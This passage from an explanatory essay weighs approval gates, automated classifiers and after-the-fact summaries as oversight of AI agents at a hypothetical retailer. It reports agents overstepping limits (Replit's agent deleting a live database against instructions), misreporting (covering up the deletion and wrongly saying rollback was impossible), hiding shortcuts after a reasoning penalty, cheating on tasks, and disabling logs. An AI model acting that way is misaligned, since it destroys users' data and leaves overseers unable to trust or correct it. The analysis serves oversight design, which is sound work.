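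Even the 25% is probably optimistic, because two people who see the same misleading request will tend to miss the same problem, and each may assume the other has checked. It would help to have one person check the customer's evidence and the other check the account's refund history.

### An automated reviewer first

Judging by Anthropic's figures, having software check actions first looks like the best remedy by far. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's classifier. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.

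That earlier account reports worse results for the classifier than the August study does. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the work's history.

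What happens after a block matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. When a command is blocked in auto mode, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. A company could instead send every blocked command to a person who can overrule the classifier. If people behaved as they did in Anthropic's test, this arrangement would stop only the 137 commands that both the person and the classifier caught, or 13%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone.

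Yan's experiment suggests that giving people a short list of suspicious actions isn't enough, though they would probably review it more carefully than a long one. In one group, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. The prompts used neutral wording, so a clear warning might have worked better. Li and colleagues found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the user and were easy to check, while other warnings often increased trust in the agent.

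The retailer should therefore let only someone outside the incident, not whoever is on duty, lift a block on its most dangerous actions. Anthropic similarly restricts sending private data outside the company. The classifier should never approve this, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Auto mode has since become the default on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given Anthropic's own figures, that advice makes sense only if people review those changes much more carefully than when they click through prompts. The retailer also can't assume that a classifier for computer commands would work on refunds, where the question is often whether a parcel arrived.

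### Project Vend's AI "CEO"

An automated approver can also be too lenient. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. It lost money during the first phase, partly because employees talked it into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a "CEO" agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve all financial decisions.

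Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. The CEO refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of the item. The shop's results improved, but Anthropic had also given Claudius newer models and better tools. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite the CEO.

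The retailer could see the same shift if it limited only discounts. It should count discounts, refunds and credits toward one total, so that an agent can't get around the limit by switching from one to another to please a customer.

Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for 400 pounds of onions, both agents were ready to agree. Another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The contract was worth only $260, so most spending limits wouldn't have caught it either. Claudius never had direct access to a payment system, and a person still had to check its purchases.

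These models are old, and Anthropic didn't measure how many of the approved requests were bad. But comparing the CEO with the classifier is useful, since both are Claude models checking a Claude agent. The classifier has a list of things to block and doesn't read the agent's arguments, whereas the CEO had general business goals and sometimes chatted with Claudius all night. Anthropic found that requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer helped more than the CEO's supervision. A retailer that wants an automated approver should probably give it a checklist and access to the order records, and keep it out of the conversation.

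### What a weak gate still does

An approval gate may be useful even when reviewers miss most errors, because it slows the agent down and makes someone responsible.

The first benefit, slowing the agent, depends on how long reviewers take. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on every refund of up to $500, a malfunctioning agent could pay out at most $24,000 in an eight-hour day, even if the reviewer approved everything. Without review, an agent that handles 960 cases a day could pay out $480,000. But a reviewer who takes 16 seconds, the median for the short description in Hossain and colleagues' study, could approve about 1,770 refunds in eight hours, so requiring approval would hardly slow the agent. A cap on refunds per hour would slow it even if the reviewer were careless.

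Responsibility is a better argument for requiring approval. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that when people supervise each step less, someone still has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, and the company has to keep evidence in case a customer disputes the result. An approval record shows who agreed to a payment and what they saw at the time, and it gives the customer a person to complain to.

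But the person who clicked "approve" may have had little chance of spotting the problem. If most people would have missed it, blaming that employee won't prevent the next loss. It is fairer to hold the manager who set the limit responsible for the whole approval step, including how many requests each reviewer gets and whether anyone has tested what share of errors reviewers catch. The retailer can keep a weak approval step for its records, as long as it sets the agent's limits as though the reviewer will miss most errors.

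## Whether a summary afterwards is adequate oversight

If reviewers miss most bad actions at an approval step, a company may be tempted to drop that step and read a report later. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) cites a survey by JumpCloud in which the share of organizations that required a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share that let agents take such actions without human involvement rose from 11% to 26%. JumpCloud sells software for managing access to company systems and benefits when companies worry about this, so the figures may exaggerate the change a little. Still, at a company that has dropped the review, people learn of a high-risk action afterwards or not at all.

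The argument that an after-the-fact summary is enough has four premises:

1. The company can still undo the harm when someone reads the report.
2. Losses between one report and the next can't exceed an amount the company can bear.
3. The report is accurate and complete.
4. Someone reads the report and can act on it.

A summary afterwards can be adequate even for actions that nobody can undo, if a limit keeps losses low. The retailer can't get a wrong $40 refund back, but it can afford to lose $40. A low limit doesn't make up for a summary that is inaccurate or that nobody reads, because the company then doesn't know what to undo or how much it has lost. Tech Jacks Solutions, an industry website, is stricter, recommending that companies review outcomes instead of decisions only when failures are both bounded and reversible. Like AWS's tiers, that rule is impractical for small refunds if the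 retailer takes it literally.

### What people can see only afterwards

Accounts departments have long checked payments after making them. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 requires US federal agencies to audit past payments and recover overpayments in any program that spends at least $1 million a year, if the audit is worth its cost.

Suppose the retailer pays 3,000 supplier invoices a month and 15 of them are duplicates worth $2,000 each. If an employee paid $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each invoice before payment, the checking costs $15,000. If the employee catches 80% of the duplicates, the retailer saves $24,000, for a net gain of $9,000. The retailer could instead pay every invoice and run a program at the end of the month that lists pairs of payments with the same supplier and amount. If the list has 40 pairs and the employee spends 15 minutes investigating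 each, the work costs $600. If this also finds 80% of the duplicates and the suppliers return 90% of the money, the retailer recovers $21,600, for a net gain of $21,000.

Checking afterwards works better with suppliers because they usually return money they owe. They want the next order, and the retailer can otherwise deduct the amount from their next invoice. Someone who gets a refund through a false claim has no such reason to pay it back.

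Software should also check for duplicates before each payment, but some patterns don't exist until several payments have gone out. A supplier might split one $14,700 job into three invoices of $4,900 to stay under a $5,000 approval limit. Someone who sees only the first invoice has no reason to refuse it.

Other patterns involve no wrong action. If the outage agent restarts the same service eleven times in a week, each restart may be minor and correct, but together they suggest a fault that an engineer should fix properly. Similarly, a reviewer could rightly approve 60 refunds for the same kettle over a week, mixed in with thousands of others, without noticing that the factory had sent a bad batch. A weekly table of refunds by product would show the kettle at the top.

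A summary also lets its reader judge many actions together. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject its plans far more often than its prompts to approve single actions, though nobody has shown that the same holds for reports on finished work. But the reader of a report isn't keeping a customer or an agent waiting, so there is less pressure to rush.

### Harm that somebody can still undo

Suppose the refund agent misreads a promotion and issues $10,000 of store credit on Monday to customers who weren't entitled to it. Customers spend about a tenth of the remaining credit each day. If someone reads a report on Tuesday, the retailer can cancel $9,000 of the credit. If the report comes the following Monday, only about $4,800 is left to cancel. If the agent had sent the money to customers' bank accounts instead, the retailer could have recovered almost none of it on either day.

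Some actions look reversible in a list of changes but aren't. The outage agent might restore an old price file, so that a $500 camera sells for $50. Anyone can correct the price in a minute, but 200 customers may already have bought the camera, and the retailer then has to choose between losing $90,000 and cancelling 200 orders. When a company decides which actions it can review in a summary afterwards, it should ask whether it can undo both the change and what other people will do in response.

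A deletion can be reversed only if the backup works, so a company shouldn't count it as reversible until someone has restored the data from the backup as a test.

### What a fault can cost between reports

The refund agent's ordinary errors cost the retailer $800 a day, so with a weekly report the loss can reach $5,600 before anyone sees it, and it keeps growing until engineers fix the agent. If the report arrives on Monday, someone reads it on Wednesday, and engineers change the agent on Thursday, an error that began just after the previous report will have lasted ten days and cost $8,000.

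These figures assume that the error rate stays constant. The retailer can't count on that, so only the cap that its payment system enforces reliably limits its losses. With a $60,000 daily cap on refunds, a badly malfunctioning agent could pay out $420,000 between weekly reports. The retailer would survive that if it had $600,000 in the bank, but a daily report would be much safer. No sensible reporting schedule is frequent enough for the outage agent, because a failed checkout that costs $200 a minute would cost $288,000 between daily reports.

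A company can estimate how often to report. Suppose a new $800-a-day fault appears every 50 days on average, and reading a report costs $50. If someone reads a report every T days, a fault runs for T/2 days on average before the next one. The retailer's average cost per day, C, is then

C = 50/T + (800 × T/2)/50 = 50/T + 8T

If the retailer reads a report every T days, the daily cost in dollars is C = 50/T + 8T, where the first term is the cost of reading and the second is the cost of waiting. C is lowest when its slope, −50/T² + 8, is zero, which gives T = 2.5 days and a cost of $40 a day. Weekly reports would cost about $63 a day and daily ones $58. So for a fault of this size, it doesn't matter much whether the retailer reads slightly too often or slightly too rarely, but daily reports also limit the rarer, larger failures.

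The formula assumes that the reader notices the fault in the first report that covers it. If the reader needs two reports to notice it, the fault runs for 1.5T days on average, and the best interval between reports falls to about a day and a half.

### Five bad refunds among a thousand

Nobody can look into 1,000 refunds a day, so the reader of a summary usually checks a sample. Whether that works depends on how many of the refunds are bad.

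Suppose five of the day's 1,000 refunds went to a thief, and the reader checks 50 at random. Each bad refund has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The reader finds at least one only about 23% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reader would have to check about 450 refunds, which at ten minutes each would take 75 hours for a single day's refunds.

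The chance is 23% only if the reader recognizes every bad refund they see. If they recognize 80% of them, it falls to about 18%.

Sampling is more likely to catch errors that continue. If the thief takes five refunds every day and the reader always recognizes them, the chance of finding at least one within a week is about 83%. Sampling works best when every copy of the agent makes the same mistake. If the agent has misread the returns policy and gets half of all refunds wrong, the reader will almost certainly notice within the first few checks.

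When errors are rare, the retailer needs a way to choose which refunds to check. Suppose a program marks the day's 100 most suspicious refunds, perhaps because the customer's account is new or the delivery address has changed, and four of the five bad refunds are among them. If the reader checks 50 of those 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad refund is about 94%, for the same amount of work. The fifth bad refund is not on the list, so the retailer should still draw part of the sample at random from all refunds, as it would for refunds below its approval limit.

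### Reports the agent writes about itself

Suppose the refund agent's daily report lists 1,000 refunds worth $40,000, all within policy. The payment provider's records show 1,012 refunds worth $40,480, because the agent sent twelve payments a second time after the connection failed and counted each of them once. The agent's report alone would not have revealed the discrepancy, but anyone who compares the two totals can see it. Checking that the refunds were within policy is harder. The payment provider has no record of whether the parcels arrived, so the retailer also needs the carrier's delivery records.

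Much worse errors occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an events business and online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's agent. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he said the agent deleted a database although he had told it not to change any code without permission. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent at first appeared to cover up what it had done. When Lemkin pressed it, it produced a confession that it had panicked, run database commands without permission and destroyed all the live data.

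Fortune (2025) adds that the agent told Lemkin a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. He recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. So the agent's reports were unreliable both about whether anything had gone wrong and about whether it could be fixed. Its confession isn't good evidence of why it deleted the data either, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation, such as panic, whatever the actual cause.

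Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion. On July 20 he called it "unacceptable". According to SFist (2025), he offered a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback system. Replit also intended to add a mode in which the agent could only plan. These changes make such a deletion impossible or easier to reverse, which is a better use of engineers' time than trying to make the agent report its work more honestly.

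An agent can also reach a correct result by a faulty method that the result doesn't reveal. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tested agents on videos of fruit flies. One agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Its answers were within the permitted margin, so they would have passed a check of the output. When the researchers went through its work, they found that it had used a single fly instead of the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

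A refund agent could similarly stop looking at delivery records and approve every claim under $50. If 98% of those claims are legitimate, its results will look as good as those of an agent that checks, until thieves notice and start filing false claims. The payment provider's totals would still match the agent's. Only a log of which records the agent opened would show that it had stopped checking.

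Asking the agent for an explanation doesn't help much. Passi and Singh argue that models' accounts of their own steps are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and that companies shouldn't have an agent audit its own actions.

### Penalizing the confession

Punishing bad reports may improve a company's reports without improving the behaviour they describe. Google found something like this in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. The run accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

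If the signs of cheating are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. It mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126, so the number it left out roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have thought the model was improving slightly.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty was probably the cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

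Reasoning during training differs from a report to a manager, and the retailer doesn't train its own models. But it does choose between versions of its agent and rewrite their instructions. If it keeps whichever version reports the fewest problems, it may favor versions that leave problems out of their reports. It would be safer to choose by the number of errors independent checks find, and to treat an error the agent reported itself as less serious than one it left out.

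*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good news, but it doesn't show whether a model discloses the cheating that remains.

Independent logs have gaps too. In February 2026, OpenAI found that it had failed to keep some of its customers' audit-log entries. Engineers fixed the fault on February 19, but neither OpenAI's own systems nor its cloud provider had a full history of the missing changes, so OpenAI could restore only some of them. An empty log could also be mistaken for a night with no activity. The retailer can at least detect such gaps by numbering its log entries, since a missing number shows that an entry is gone.

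### Who reads the report, and what they can do about it

Before Knight Capital's 2012 losses, its system sent staff 97 emails that nobody was assigned to read. OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 was better organized, and people responded to what it found, but ten weeks still passed between the first activity behind the Hugging Face breach and the public disclosure. The dates come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

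| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | The activity begins |
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI sees some of it |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident, but its leaders don't know the significance of what the team saw in May |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
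| July 19 | Another alert starts a wider investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| September 25 | OpenAI's chief executive describes a review of its agents' internet use as "extensive and ongoing" |

A good weekly summary might have helped here. The team that saw the activity in May and the people who handled the July incident each knew only part of what had happened. With a summary, someone with the authority to stop the evaluations could have read about the May activity about six weeks before the breach. But on-call staff looked at the June alert and decided to carry on, so showing the information to someone with some authority wasn't enough.

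A summary written soon after the events may be incomplete. The chief executive's remark in September came 66 days after the disclosure (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*), and SiliconANGLE reported that month that OpenAI was still notifying people whom its models had affected in less serious ways. If a company with OpenAI's resources needs more than two months to work out everything its agents did, an ordinary company can't assume that a weekly summary covers everything from that week. It should date each summary and reissue it when it learns more.

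OpenAI has since promised to respond faster. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes plans to improve alerts and to centralize and strengthen its incident handling, and the company is spending more on automated monitoring so that it can intervene sooner. A retailer that makes a similar promise should write down specific times. For example, it could require the head of customer service to open the refund report by ten each morning and decide by noon whether anything needs to stop, with the power to suspend the agent without asking anyone.

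The report must also be short enough to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If each of the retailer's 1,000 daily refunds produced a log that long, reading them would take 500 hours a day.

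### *The Oversight Fallacy* and a reply

Passi and Singh think agents will always need human oversight, because an agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan or when it carries out the plan. But they consider it a fallacy to believe that a company has oversight once it has put a person somewhere in the process.

They argue that a person needs four things: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, a view of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and the chance to step in before the damage spreads. Companies that build agents mostly provide the chance to step in, because a pause button is easier to make than a usable account of the agent's work. But someone who doesn't know what the agent has done can't tell when to press the button. If something goes wrong, the company can blame the person who was supposedly in charge.

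In this account, summaries afterwards are poor oversight because there is often too much information, scattered across too many systems, and it arrives after the failure. More reliable agents can make the problem worse, because a reader who has seen fifty clean reports will probably skim the next one.

One reply is that a company doesn't need a person to read everything. Software can compare the agent's refunds with the payment provider's records, rank the suspicious ones and draw a random sample, so the person reads ten lines instead of 7,230 words. The laboratory's own practice supports this. In another of its tasks, an agent had to tell from video when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a simple graph of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier. The retailer could check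 refunds as a share of sales in the same way. But a quick check like this can miss errors. Passi and Singh point out that the graph would still look right if the agent's labels were all off by one frame.

The fieldwork also comes from science, where a result is of little use without a sound method. But a retailer mostly wants to know whether each refund was correct, and it can often check that against a delivery record without knowing how the agent decided. The agent that approves every claim under $50 is the exception, so the retailer should log what the agent looks up as well as what it pays.

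The objections to summaries also apply to approval gates, some of them more strongly. Passi and Singh think that watching an agent while it works is harder than auditing it afterwards, because the reader has to take in the same large amount of information in less time. Someone who approves a request in 16 seconds knows less about it than someone who spends ten minutes reviewing it the next day. Their evidence is therefore a good reason not to rely on raw logs or the agent's own explanations, but a much weaker reason to replace a well-designed summary of small refunds with an approval step.

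*The Human Oversight Fallacy* regards human oversight as a necessary safeguard but argues that the EU's AI Act assumes too much about people's judgment, what they can know, and who is responsible. This fits fairly well with the evidence on summaries afterwards, which can work, but only if the company provides the necessary records, time and authority.

### What an adequate summary contains

For the refund agent, a daily summary should contain at least the following:

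- The number and value of refunds from the payment provider's records, next to the agent's own figures, with any difference explained.
- Every refund that was unusual for its size, its recipient or the evidence behind it, in order of expected loss.
- A random sample of the rest, with the delivery record and the customer's claim side by side.
- Trends by product, reason, recipient and version of the agent, so that slow changes are visible.
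- Requests that the system blocked, actions that failed, and complaints from customers. Outsiders sometimes notice a problem first, as Hugging Face did.
- Any gap in the logs.
- For each action that the retailer can still reverse, the time by which somebody has to do it.

The reader should record what they checked and decided. The retailer should also occasionally plant a few known errors in the report, as it would at an approval gate. If nobody mentions them, the report isn't working as oversight, however complete it is.

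Even a good summary is not enough for an action that could, the first time it happens, do more harm than the company can bear or undo. For the retailer, such actions include publishing customers' personal data, deleting records without a tested backup, and making any payment large enough to put the business at risk. They also include closing the account of someone who earns a living on the marketplace, which the retailer should already be sending to a person. The retailer should first ask whether the agent needs to be able to do these things at all. If it does, each action should wait for a careful reviewer's approval, and a hard cap should limit the damage when the reviewer makes a mistake.

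Changes to the agent's own limits, permissions or logs belong in the same group, even when they cost nothing. For example, an agent that can switch off its logging can leave the person who reads the summary the next morning with no record of what it did.
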